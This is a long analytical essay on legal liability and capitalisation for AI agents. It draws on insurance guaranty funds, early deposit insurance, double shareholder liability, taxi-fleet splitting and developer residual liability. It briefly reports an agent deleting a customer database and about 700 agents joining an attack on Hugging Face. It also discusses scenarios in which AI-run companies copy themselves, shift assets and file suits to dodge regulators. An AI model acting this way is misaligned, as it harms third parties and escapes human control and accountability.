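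About 500 sole traders and unlimited partnerships would have been exempt from the asset freeze, presumably because their owners are already personally liable for the business's debts. In *Capital deduction for redress* (2024), the SBPP, a panel that represents smaller firms, supported the principle and raised concerns only about how the rules would work in practice. The FCA evidently worried that owners would act before the rules came in. It wrote to chief executives, warning them not to avoid paying compensation by restructuring, selling clients or overpaying dividends.

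In December 2025 the regulator dropped the proposal (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA confirms it will not take forward capital deduction for redress proposals*, 2025). It said other changes affecting the advice market had altered its priorities. It still expects firms to plan for what they may owe and says it will look closely at sales of client books, but it has no rule that automatically keeps the money in the firm.

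The proposal resembles the clause in the Delaware draft that counts contingent liabilities against an AIC's capital. Both work best when harm appears slowly. An adviser can look back at pension advice it has given and estimate the cost of putting it right. When an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, its owner has nothing to estimate beforehand, so the pool has to be large enough from the first day. The British rule would work much better for an agent that had been giving thousands of people bad tax advice.

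### Insurers that guarantee one another

An insurer that covers an AI agent can fail too. Regulators set solvency standards to prevent this, and American states also have guaranty funds, which pay claims against failed insurers. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) describes the typical fund as holding no reserves. When an insurer fails, the fund charges the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, regardless of how likely each one is to fail. Most states cap the charge at 2 percent of premiums a year, and cap what the fund pays at around $300,000 to $500,000 per claim.

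States enacted these guaranty fund laws at different times between 1969 and 1982, so researchers could compare insurers before and after. The main study is *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997). Its working-paper version, *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith, 1996), reports that insurers' investments became riskier after a state adopted a fund. Because states adopted the funds at different times, a single national event is less likely to explain the change.

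The increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. Shareholders keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while the guaranty fund bears much of the loss if the investment bankrupts the company. Mutuals have no shareholders who could gain this way. Wells, Epermanis and colleagues found a similar difference among life insurers in the 1980s, when managers of stock companies were more likely than managers of mutuals to shift into risky assets such as junk bonds. Both findings support Trout's preference for mutuals as insurers of AI developers.

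Bohn and Hall looked for a different kind of risk-taking, rapid growth in premiums. Selling insurance resembles borrowing, because the insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later. A nearly bankrupt insurer would struggle to get a loan, but it can sell more policies if customers trust the guaranty fund to pay their claims. Of 135 insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995, more than 35 percent had increased their inflation-adjusted premium income by over half in the two years before failing. Growth this fast was less than half as common among solvent insurers of similar size.

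The fast-growing insurers that failed had also shifted towards "long-tail" insurance, where claims can arrive years after the premium is paid. Its share of their business rose from 31 to 70 percent, but barely changed at the other insurers that failed. Most of the increase came from liability cover for individuals, chiefly car insurance, and less came from cover for companies. That makes sense if customers' trust in the guarantee drove the growth, since company claims are more likely to exceed the funds' limits and corporate buyers probably know more about the rules.

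This pattern is suggestive, but Bohn and Hall acknowledge that it doesn't prove the guaranty funds caused the growth. An insurer that expands quickly into business it doesn't understand may fail for that reason, with or without a guarantee. Bohn and Hall also found that failed insurers were less likely to have grown fast in states with more examiners per insurer. The effect was modest, as having 10 percent more examiners was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of fast growth.

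A later test suggests that customers might not check insurers much even without a guarantee. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared insurance that state funds cover with insurance they don't. If guarantees make customers careless, a risky insurer should lose uncovered business faster than covered business. The difference was generally small, except among insurers that lost an A− rating, a key threshold in the industry. Their uncovered business grew more slowly than their covered business, by as much as 14.9 percent among commercial insurers. Customers seem to react to a simple public grade and to little else. A similar grade for AI agents might therefore influence the businesses that buy them, and a guarantee would weaken that influence.

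Guaranty funds can also drive away safer firms. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, studied how solvent home insurers respond when a competitor gets into trouble. They compared each insurer's business in states where it would have to help pay for the failure with its business in states where it would not. Insurers sold less in the affected states and were more likely to leave them. They began pulling back before the competitor formally failed, when a smaller market share could still reduce what they would owe.

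Insurers often fail after hurricanes or fires, and those disasters might make other insurers leave anyway. But business also shrank after failures unrelated to the weather, including one caused by an accounting error. The drop was more than twice as large in states that did not let insurers deduct the charge from their taxes. New York, which collects the money in advance, had no significant drop. New York is only one state, but together these tests are good evidence that the charge itself drives insurers away.

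An AI fund that charged developers after each accident could have the same effect. Suppose twenty developers each have a $2 million pool and a 5 percent annual chance of a $10 million accident. They will have one accident a year on average, and the fund will need about $400,000 from each developer to cover the remaining $8 million. A developer that cut its own risk to 1 percent would pay nearly as much, on top of the $230,000 it spent on care. It might reasonably sell fewer agents or leave the market. The fund could avoid this by collecting risk-based contributions in advance, if it could measure risk.

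### Deposit insurance in the American farm states

The largest body of evidence on guarantees comes from banking. Deposit insurance stops bank runs, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once and can ruin a sound bank. This benefit has no counterpart for AI agents. The drawback of deposit insurance is that depositors stop caring whether their bank is sound.

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits in the banks they chartered. Each bank paid a small annual contribution based mostly on its deposits and could owe more in an emergency. National banks, which had federal charters, operated in the same towns but could not join. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used this difference in eligibility to measure the effects of insurance.

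The study covers about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks from 1900 to 1920, in six of the states with insurance and in neighboring states without it. It compares insured banks with national banks in the same places, which faced the same local economy, and with state banks elsewhere, which had similar charters. By its estimates, insurance raised a bank's deposits by 30.8 percent and its loans by 24.9 percent compared with what it would otherwise have had. The table shows the total predicted change for each kind of bank once insurance began.

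| Kind of bank | Change in deposits | Change in loans |
|---|---|---|
| Insured state banks | +15.6% | +25.2% |
| State banks in states without insurance | −1.4% | +6.8% |
| National banks in states with insurance | −13.8% | −6.5% |

Insured banks took deposits from nearby national banks, and small insured banks gained the most. They lent out more of their assets, kept less cash and held little more capital than the law required. Much of the money went to farmers, because World War I had nearly doubled crop prices. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured banking systems collapsed and left depositors with losses. The insurance funds could cover an occasional bank failure, but not the failure of many banks in the same region that had all relied on high crop prices.

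The dates support the view that insurance caused the shift. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that had no effect until later legislation activated them, in 1911 and 1916 respectively. If a local boom had produced both the laws and the growth, state banks should have surged in 1909. They pulled clearly ahead only after the insurance began.

Calomiris and Jaremski also report that small rural banks campaigned for the insurance, while large city banks objected to paying for other people's farm loans. Where membership was voluntary, many banks stayed out (at least 35 percent in Kansas), and insured banks changed their behavior less. Some large state banks took out national charters instead of joining. A voluntary fund for AI, like the one in the European Parliament's resolution that offered contributors limited liability, could likewise attract the developers that expected to gain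 most from it.

Other studies did not find that deposit insurance increased risk-taking. Calomiris and Jaremski cite a 2015 working paper by Aldunate that compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began. It found faster growth in deposits, but no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference from their own results to its smaller sample, and a single year may also be too short for bad loans to show up. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes a study of modern banks from 1994 to 2015, which found that those relying more on insured deposits generally took less risk or about the same. A bank with steady deposits is under less pressure to chase profits, and regulators watch it closely.

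Both results can be right. The early state funds charged little for risk, and their rules on capital and cash were often too weak to keep banks solvent. Modern deposit insurance comes with much closer supervision, and Abramson and colleagues note that banks now pay risk-based contributions in advance. A fund for AI agents would probably start out more like Nebraska's fund in 1911, because officials do not yet agree on how to measure how safe a developer is.

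### When shareholders owed more than they had invested

For about seventy years, American banking also had a rule that worked in the opposite direction, called double liability. Shareholders in a failed bank lost their investment and could also owe up to the par value of their shares, the face amount set when the bank issued them. Someone holding ten shares with a $100 par value could owe another $1,000. The rule covered all national banks, but the rules for state-chartered banks varied by state. Congress began to abolish double liability for national banks in 1933, as it introduced federal deposit insurance.

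Benjamin Esty's 1998 study, *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules. Banks whose owners had more to lose held fewer risky assets, and their share values fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into risky assets when their net worth fell. Owners with limited liability have the most reason to gamble at that point, as the failing insurers seem to have done.

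Richard Grossman reached a more qualified conclusion in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* in 2001. State banks with double liability took less risk than those without it in fairly calm periods, but not in times of widespread financial distress. One possible reason is that a depression also ruins the shareholders, so the threat of having to pay more no longer deters them just when many banks are failing. A careful bank may also fail in a depression because even well-chosen borrowers cannot repay.

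Later work gives strong evidence that extra shareholder liability reduced bank distress even in the Great Depression, the worst banking crisis in American history. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues, compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighboring states with different liability rules. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 percent more often than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. Comparing neighbors helps to separate the effect of the liability rule from that of the local economy. The study doesn't show that shareholders could pay everything they owed, so depositors could still have been left short when banks did fail.

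*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, provides the most direct evidence on the people who make decisions. It studies New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. Bank managers usually owned shares and could owe money if the bank failed. Under the old law, a wife's property largely passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two managers of similar banks could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

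Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep renewing loans to borrowers who could not repay. In the depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and more deposits. The effect was strongest where the wife came from a relatively wealthy family, as expected if protected wealth was the cause. Managers who married later would tend to be younger, which might explain some of the difference in caution, but not why the wife's wealth mattered.

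Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no evidence that counties where bankers had more protection from liability gained additional capital investment, even though limited liability is supposed to encourage useful investment. County totals could hide a small benefit, but the extra losses at the banks were large enough to detect.

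## Many small agents built on one model: splitting the risk and sharing the defect

Splitting means dividing one activity among many thinly funded entities so that only one of them is liable for each accident. A shareholder in a nineteenth-century bank who wanted to escape double liability could not set up a new bank for each loan, because founding one took a charter, premises and months of work. The owner of an AI agent can come much closer to doing this, because a company that exists only to hold an agent needs just a registration form, some money and access to a model.

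Agents also differ from trucks and fuel tanks because thousands of them may run on the same model. A fault in that model, or shared defect, can cause harm through all of them at once. Shared defects are a problem for insurers and compensation funds, which rely on accidents happening separately.

### One company for each task

Suppose the developer in the running example also deploys its agent, which manages databases for ten groups of customers. If one company does all the work and holds $2 million in capital, an accident can cost the developer $2 million, so it spends $69,000 a year on care. If it instead sets up ten companies, one for each group, and puts $200,000 into each, the agent, the customers and the total capital stay the same, but the victims of any one accident can collect at most $200,000. The first dollar of care would then save the developer only 20 cents in expected damages,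 so it spends nothing, and the chance of an accident rises from 5 percent to 10 percent.

Splitting saves this developer $149,000 a year and costs victims $580,000. Even a split into two companies with $1 million each would have reduced care to zero.

A minimum capital requirement for each company may not help much. A firm with $20 million in a single company could pay for the $10 million accident in full, so it would spend $230,000 on care. If it divides the money among ten companies, spending on care falls to $69,000, and with twenty companies it falls to zero. Each of the twenty would meet a legal minimum of $1 million, but in practice a victim could collect no more than that minimum, even though the firm would still have $20 million in total.

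Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a similar argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). When entities cost almost nothing to create, capital requirements for each entity become ineffective, and putting a few agents in each entity still preserves most of the liability shield. For example, a deployer that grouped 100 equally funded agents into companies of five would still expose only a twentieth of its capital to claims from an accident, so banning one-agent companies would achieve little.

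Splitting adds expense and paperwork. Each Delaware AIC would owe $1,000 a year in tax, so ten would cost $10,000 if one company could own them all. Each would also need its own accounts and contracts, although agents could do much of that work. A fixed minimum of capital for each company would tie up more money as the number of companies grows. But if the requirement depends on the size of the business, as with Delaware's test of "sufficient capital", dividing the work may divide the requirement too.

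An owner can also split work over time. If ten tasks run one after another, the owner could open a company for the first, close it, and put the same $200,000 into a company for the second. This would help the owner most when harm takes months to discover, as with bad tax advice, because the company that gave the advice may no longer exist by then.

New York taxi owners were splitting their fleets into separate companies by the 1960s. A cab that ran down and severely injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance. Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies, arguing that they were one business with the same finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garage.

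In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton personally. It reasoned that someone with a single cab could lawfully form a company and buy the minimum insurance, so owning many such companies was not fraud either. The court said that if the $10,000 minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately left the companies with too little money, and that the legislature had not meant the minimum to protect owners who could afford more insurance.

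The court said that a victim who proved that all ten companies formed one business might collect from the other nine, but could reach Carlton only by showing that he was carrying on the business in a personal capacity. Walkovszky rewrote the complaint to allege this, and the courts let it proceed. For the developer with ten agent companies, a successful one-business argument would restore the $2 million pool and the $69,000 of care. The developer's other assets would still be safe, and before any accident it could reasonably hope that a victim would fail to prove the connection.

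### Borrowing to put assets out of reach

New York's taxi owners were still dividing their fleets in the 1990s. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe large fleets split among companies with two or three cabs each, an arrangement one judge called "a legalized racket". Taxi and livery accidents in the city rose 41 percent during the decade. Splitting may have had little to do with the increase, but it clearly left victims with less compensation. A jury awarded Edward Shalala $3.2 million for an accident that left him permanently disabled, but he settled for $132,000. Thomas Armstrong collected $10,000 of a million-dollar award.

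Each cab had one very valuable asset, its medallion, a transferable city license worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, and the lenders had first claim on them, so there was often little left for a victim who tried to seize one.

Che and Spier illustrate this with an owner who borrows $300 to buy a medallion. The business will certainly earn another $200, but it has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A lender with first claim on the medallion gets its $300 back even after an accident, so in this simple example it charges no interest, and the victim receives the remaining $200. If the victim were paid first, the lender would lose everything in an accident and would ask for a repayment of about $333. Giving the lender priority shifts an average of $30 from victims to the owner.

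Paying the lender before the victim makes the owner more careful if the amount borrowed stays the same. When the lender comes first, the loan is interest-free and the owner keeps $200 if there is no accident. Otherwise the owner has to repay $333 and keeps only $167, and so has less to lose. But the owner can also borrow more. An owner could borrow $500 against everything the business will have, buy the medallion for $300 and take the other $200 as a dividend. The lender would collect the full $500 with or without an accident, so the victim would get nothing and the owner would have nothing left in the business to protect.

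Che and Spier compare several rules that would keep an owner from borrowing to escape liability. Paying victims before lenders removes the reason to overborrow, but it also raises the interest rate, which leaves the owner in the example with $167 at stake. Making the lender pay whatever the victim cannot collect gives the owner even less reason to take care, because the lender would ask for about $389 and leave the owner only $111 to lose. Che and Spier prefer to pay lenders first up to a fixed limit, and to pay victims before any debt beyond it. With a limit of $300, the owner would keep $200 at stake and could not escape liability by borrowing more.

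A company that runs an AI agent may own nothing like a medallion, but it may have customers who pay monthly fees. It could sell the right to those fees to a separate company and pass the proceeds to its owner. This is a form of securitization, which firms have used to raise money from oil and gas reserves and David Bowie used for royalties on old albums. The sale protects the owner only if the proceeds leave the company, because victims could otherwise collect them. The Delaware draft helps victims by restricting payments to an AIC's member, while an A-corp doesn't have to keep any fixed amount.

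In 1996 the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that arrangements like these were causing the American liability system to fail. Thirty years later, large companies still pay large judgments, so becoming judgment-proof must have drawbacks that limit how many firms do it.

### Why a careless contractor can be expensive

A contractor with few assets takes too little care, and a firm that hands it dangerous work may have to pay for some of the resulting accidents. In *Liability and organizational choice* (2002), Brooks uses a model to show that this extra liability can outweigh the benefit of using such a contractor.

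In the running example, a company that runs an agent itself and is fully liable pays $330,000 a year for care and damages. It could instead hire a contractor with $200,000 in assets, who takes no care and charges $20,000 a year to cover the damages it expects to pay. If victims can never collect from the hiring company, the company saves $310,000 a year. But if courts make it pay for the rest of the harm in half of all accidents, it expects to pay $490,000 a year on top of the contractor's fee, which is more than running the agent itself would cost. Contracting out is cheaper only if the company expects to pay in fewer than about a third of accidents.

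Brooks applied the model to the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 led to higher liability. Ringleb and Wiggins inferred the opposite from the growth of small firms in hazardous industries, and the shippers who prepared to put each tanker in its own company are also hard to reconcile with Brooks's finding. Firms may have responded differently because a famous oil company can expect a lawsuit whoever owns the ship, while a little-known shipper has a better chance of protecting its other assets.

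An agent can also harm the company that deploys it, as happened to PocketOS. That risk gives the company good reason not to give the work to a careless contractor, as does the chance that courts might find it negligent in choosing one. But both reasons depend on losses reaching the company. If the victims are strangers and a liability shield covers those losses, the company has little reason left to avoid careless contractors.

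### A thousand agents with the same fault

Insurance works because most policyholders don't have an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect ten a year, costing $100 million. More than 99.5 percent of years will have 19 or fewer, so $190 million, or $190,000 per agent, will nearly always cover the year's claims.

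If all the risk comes from a shared defect, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Its $190 million would cover less than 2 percent of that. Adding another thousand agents on the same model would double both the premiums and the loss, so pooling them doesn't spread the risk.

Most groups of agents would fall between these extremes. A standard formula in statistics converts *n* correlated risks into an equivalent number of independent ones:

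n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' accidents, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. Even if ρ is 0.05, a thousand agents spread the risk about as well as twenty independent ones.

Nobody has enough accident data to estimate ρ for agents on a commercial model. Agents with the same model can have different instructions, permissions and backups, so a fault that is disastrous for one deployer may be harmless for another. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which shows that many agents can misbehave together. But those agents were all part of OpenAI's testing and may have influenced one another, so the attack is an imperfect guide to ordinary use. One advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct a fault once and protect every agent that uses the new version.

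A shared defect partly cancels the owner's benefit from splitting, but it doesn't help victims much. If the same fault causes a $10 million accident at each of the ten companies that hold $200,000 apiece, the owner loses all $2 million. The victims lose $100 million and recover 2% of it.

### What a solvency rule leaves out

European insurers must hold enough capital to cover their losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5 percent, so they should run out of money no more than once in 200 years. A similar rule for a large group of agents would limit the probability that losses exceed the capital behind them, but it would not account for how large those losses could be.

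Suppose the only risk is a shared defect that has a 0.4 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm across 1,000 agents. There would be no loss in 99.6 percent of years, so an insurer with no capital would meet the 99.5 percent standard. It would still meet the standard if the harm were $10 trillion.

| Annual chance of the shared defect | Expected harm per year | Capital required by a 99.5% rule |
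|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $10 billion |
| 0.6% | $60 million | $10 billion |
| 0.4% | $40 million | None |
| 0.1% | $10 million | None |

A developer that reduces the chance from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, but its capital requirement stays the same because it was already zero. Cutting the chance from 2 percent to 0.6 percent prevents even more harm and also earns no reduction. The requirement falls only when the chance drops below 0.5 percent, and then it falls by the full $10 billion. This gives everyone involved a strong reason to argue that the chance is just below 0.5 percent. Estimates of the probability of such rare events can differ enormously, as they did for nuclear accidents in the 1970s.

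When ordinary accidents are included, the rule requires slightly less capital if the defect becomes less likely. If the 1,000 agents also have the independent 1 percent risk described above, the insurer needs about $210 million when the chance of the defect is 0.4 percent and $190 million when it is 0.1 percent. If capital costs 5 percent a year, holding $20 million less saves about $1 million a year, one-thirtieth of the harm prevented. This fits Zucca's conclusion that a 99.5 percent rule can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures "almost entirely unrewarded".

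An insurer could in principle reward the developer for reducing the risk by lowering its premium, even if the capital rule does not. The fair annual premium for full cover would fall by $30 million if the risk fell to 0.1 percent. But an insurer with $210 million can lose only $210 million, so the improvement is worth at most about $630,000 a year to its shareholders. The insurer is itself judgment-proof, so it has too little reason to charge for losses it could not pay.

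The 99.5 percent standard still works for its usual purpose of keeping insurers solvent in nearly every year, and an insurer with many unrelated risks can meet it at a reasonable cost. The problem is using a solvency test to decide how much a developer should gain from making its model safer.

### The developer's share of the loss

Deployers can limit the damage from a shared defect by restricting what their agents may do, but only the developer can remove the defect from the model. In Zucca's account, the developer's incentive to take care therefore becomes the most important one, although current law makes developers pay for very little of the damage their faulty models cause. Contracts like those in the PocketOS case limit what customers can recover, and people with no contract usually have to prove negligence.

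Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitization. Typically, a bank (the originator) makes thousands of loans and sells them to a separate entity, which raises the money from investors. The bank is paid up front, so if it keeps none of the risk, it loses little when borrowers default. Junior investors take the first losses, and senior investors lose money only after the junior investors' stake is used up.

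The developer corresponds to the originator, since it creates the risk and passes most of it on. The deployers' pools are like junior investors, because they absorb the first losses. Victims are like senior investors, because they bear whatever the pools cannot pay. But senior investors can examine the loans, ask for more interest or refuse to buy, while accident victims cannot set a price for the risk they carry. Senior claims are also especially exposed to losses that arrive together, because the junior layer can absorb a few defaults, but a fault common to all the loans can exhaust it at once.

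In Zucca's model, the developer takes efficient care only if it retains nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, it has to bear the full harm its defects cause.

The example with 1,000 agents suggests why those two answers differ. Suppose each agent has a $2 million pool, so deployers can pay $2 billion of the $10 billion, leaving victims to bear the other $8 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of the defect from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent saves each deployer $6,000 a year in expected losses. If deployers can see that the model is safer, they will together pay up to $6 million more for it. The developer then needs to be liable only for the remaining $8 billion. Reducing that risk saves it another $24 million, which brings its total reward to $30 million, equal to the expected harm prevented. If deployers cannot see that the model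 is safer, they will not pay extra, so the developer has the right incentive only if it is liable for all $10 billion.

Rules made after the 2008 financial crisis generally require someone on the selling side of a securitization, often the originator, to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. If the developer kept the same share of the $8 billion, which is $400 million, the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by $1.2 million a year.

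| Developer's yearly gain from the precaution | Deployers can see the safer model | Deployers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $6 million | $0 |
| Liable for 5% of what deployers cannot pay | $7.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Liable for all that deployers cannot pay | $30 million | $24 million |
| Liable for the full harm | $36 million | $30 million |

If the precaution costs $5 million a year, a developer liable for 5 percent will take it only if deployers can see the improvement. If it costs $25 million, that developer will skip it in either case, although the precaution is still worth taking. The last row also shows that full liability can lead to too much precaution when deployers already pay more for safety, unless the developer's payments cover deployers' own losses and so remove their reason to pay extra.

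Zucca acknowledges that the comparison with 5 percent is limited because the securitization rule serves a different purpose. Investors in securities can partly protect themselves through prices and contracts, so the originator's stake does not have to provide the whole incentive. The comparison shows how far the efficient share is from a familiar legal requirement, but legislators can't use it to determine what share would be practical for AI.

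Developers also have reasons other than liability to prevent a shared failure. Suppose a $10 billion disaster would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. The same precaution would then save it $6 million a year in expected losses, enough to justify spending $5 million. For a developer with a valuable reputation, the lost business could easily matter more than a 5 percent share of the damages. It would matter less to a developer that was close to failing, or that expected its competitors to suffer just as much from the bad publicity.

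### Companies run by software that can copy itself

Carlton divided a taxi fleet with ordinary legal paperwork. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, worry about companies that software could run and multiply with no human in charge. They discuss these machine corporations, or M-corps, as part of a wider argument against legal personhood for AI. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that an AI running a company would in effect inherit the rights that companies have accumulated over centuries.

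In the main scenario of *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one person controls many false identities, except that each identity here would be a real company with the right to sue.

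Hoel and Aguirre also point out that nobody could send an M-corp to prison. It could therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. Splitting lowers the expected fine. Suppose a violation earns $50,000 and carries a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine. A well-funded company expects to lose $200,000 and obeys the rule, but a company with only $100,000 expects to lose at most $20,000 and breaks it.

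The scenario is a prediction about companies that mostly do not exist yet. The point about prison also matters more for deliberate crimes than for the careless accidents that tort law usually handles, since a manager who tests a product too little rarely goes to jail. The designs closest to becoming law also require people, since a Delaware AIC must have a named member and an A-corp must have human owners. The argument is more convincing about speed, because software could move to a new company before the first lawsuit was heard.

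One reply is that governments can already dissolve the companies they create. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that AI-run corporations therefore threaten human control less than AIs with natural rights would. This is right for one company registered at home, but it helps less if the assets have moved before the company is dissolved, or if the company is registered abroad, for example in the Marshall Islands. Hoel and Aguirre leave open how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

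Their main proposal, Markovic reports, is that a known person should actually control each company and answer for its conduct. They also propose a national register that would link each AI agent to a human supervisor through an identifier like a license plate. They have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to act as the responsible human. Trucking had a similar problem when owners registered new carriers in relatives' names.

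Arbel and colleagues agree that agents need reliable identification, but they expect AI-run companies, or "A-corps", to help provide it. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human, much as banking rules connect a payment to a known customer. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. An A-corp is meant to supply both, because a register would name its human owner, and its AI managers would share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

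Thin identity would make splitting much easier to detect. A victim could look up one A-corp, find its owner, and then find the owner's nine other A-corps, but might still be unable to collect from them. As Arbel and colleagues explain, the law would treat each A-corp as a single legal actor, however many AIs ran it. Ten A-corps would be ten legal actors, each with its own assets, and a court would still need a reason to combine them. Walkovszky already knew that the ten taxi companies were connected, and the register would only have helped him prove it.

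AI managers also have less incentive to take care if they are copies. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI to avoid accidents because paying damages would leave it with fewer resources for its goals. Suppose ten copies with the same goal run ten A-corps with $200,000 each. An accident that bankrupts one A-corp still leaves $1.8 million for the shared goal, just as it would leave a human owner with nine healthy companies. If each copy cared only about its own A-corp, an accident could wipe out all the resources it cared about, but that loss would still be no more than $200,000.

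Another proposal from late 2026 would use network access for enforcement. Seán Boddy and colleagues suggest a "digital collar" that identifies an agent's capabilities and the person responsible for it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). An agent with no identifiable owner could incorporate, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. This requirement would cover the orphaned agents that Delaware's draft leaves out and keep unfunded copies off the open network. Whether it limited splitting would depend on how much in assets or insurance each new copy needed. If the amount were small, an agent could meet the requirement for many copies and still leave each victim with very little to collect.

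*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is more skeptical, warning that new legal persons could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". A public register of owners would make hiding harder, but it would reveal little about shared defects. A thousand companies with different owners would look unrelated in the register even if they all ran the same version of the same model. An insurer would also need the register to list each company's model and version to tell how many of its policies might face claims on the same day.

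## Making the developer pay what the pool cannot

If a register listed the model behind each agent, victims could find out which developer to seek payment from when the agent's own money ran out. Under a residual liability rule, that developer would have to pay some or all of what the pool could not.

### How large a share the developer has to bear

In the running example, a developer puts $2 million into an agent's pool and an accident costs $10 million, so $8 million remains unpaid. If the law makes the developer pay a share *s* of that remainder, each accident costs it

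$2 million + *s* · $8 million

and it takes as much care as if the pool were that large.

| Developer's share of the unpaid loss | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm left with victims | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $69,000 | 5% | $400,000 | $569,000 |
| 5% | $88,000 | 4.2% | $317,000 | $504,000 |
| 25% | $139,000 | 2.5% | $150,000 | $389,000 |
| 50% | $179,000 | 1.7% | $67,000 | $346,000 |
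| 100% | $230,000 | 1% | $0 | $330,000 |

A 5 percent share, like the one sellers of securitized loans must keep, makes little difference, but a 50 percent share achieves more than nine-tenths of the possible reduction in total cost. This may seem to conflict with Zucca's conclusion, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that efficient care requires the developer to retain nearly all of what deployers cannot pay.

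A half share is nearly enough here only because the developer can buy care in small amounts, and the last few precautions prevent little more harm than they cost. Other precautions are all or nothing. The developer would buy the $100,000 backup system, which cuts the harm from an accident to $2 million, only if its share were at least 43 percent. In the previous section's shared-defect example, it would pay $25 million a year to make the defect less likely only if its share were at least 79 percent, even with deployers paying extra for a safer model.

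The table also assumes that the developer funds the pool. If a deployer funds it and cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer stands to lose only its share of the $8 million. With a 5 percent share, the developer then spends nothing on care, and with a 50 percent share it spends $139,000 instead of $179,000. So Zucca's stricter conclusion seems the better guide for legislators, who will rarely know which precautions a developer is considering.

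Deployers could take advantage of a developer that has to pay the whole remainder. A deployer that cuts its pool from $2 million to $200,000 raises the developer's bill for a $10 million accident from $8 million to $9.8 million. The developer could respond by refusing to supply uninsured deployers, charging more for risky uses or limiting what their agents can delete. It would have good reason to, because a deployer with $200,000 can't keep a promise to reimburse more than that.

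In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan raises a harder objection to strict liability for developers. A model that finds weaknesses in software may help some attackers but help defenders more. A developer that gives the model away earns nothing from the defenders, yet under strict liability it could have to pay for the attacks. It might then withhold a model that does more good than harm.

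Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which lets a court consider those benefits, and argues that it also gives better incentives when a defendant might become insolvent. To help victims who cannot find out how a developer tested its model, he proposes a malfunction rule. A jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. A judge might even require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

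The malfunction rule would come close to residual liability for the most obvious failures, and it would spare developers whose models worked as intended but helped a criminal. It would do less about accidents that look like ordinary mistakes. A reasonable compromise might be to limit residual liability to harm caused by defects in the model. Zucca describes the developer's duty in the same way.

### Treating the agent like an employee

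A delivery driver who injures a pedestrian often cannot pay the damages, so the law lets the pedestrian collect from the driver's employer, even if the employer was careful. This is called vicarious liability. Some scholars would apply it to AI by making users and developers pay when an agent does something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a person did it. The Delaware draft would instead stop victims of a well-funded AIC from arguing that the company acted as its owner's agent.

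Ramakrishnan finds several gaps in the comparison with employment. An employer generally pays only for wrongs connected to the job. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, a court would have to stretch the rule to make the user or developer pay. Vicarious liability also fails when a developer posts a model online for anyone to download, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. Similarly, a charity that trains a young man is not his employer when he later does something wrong at another job.

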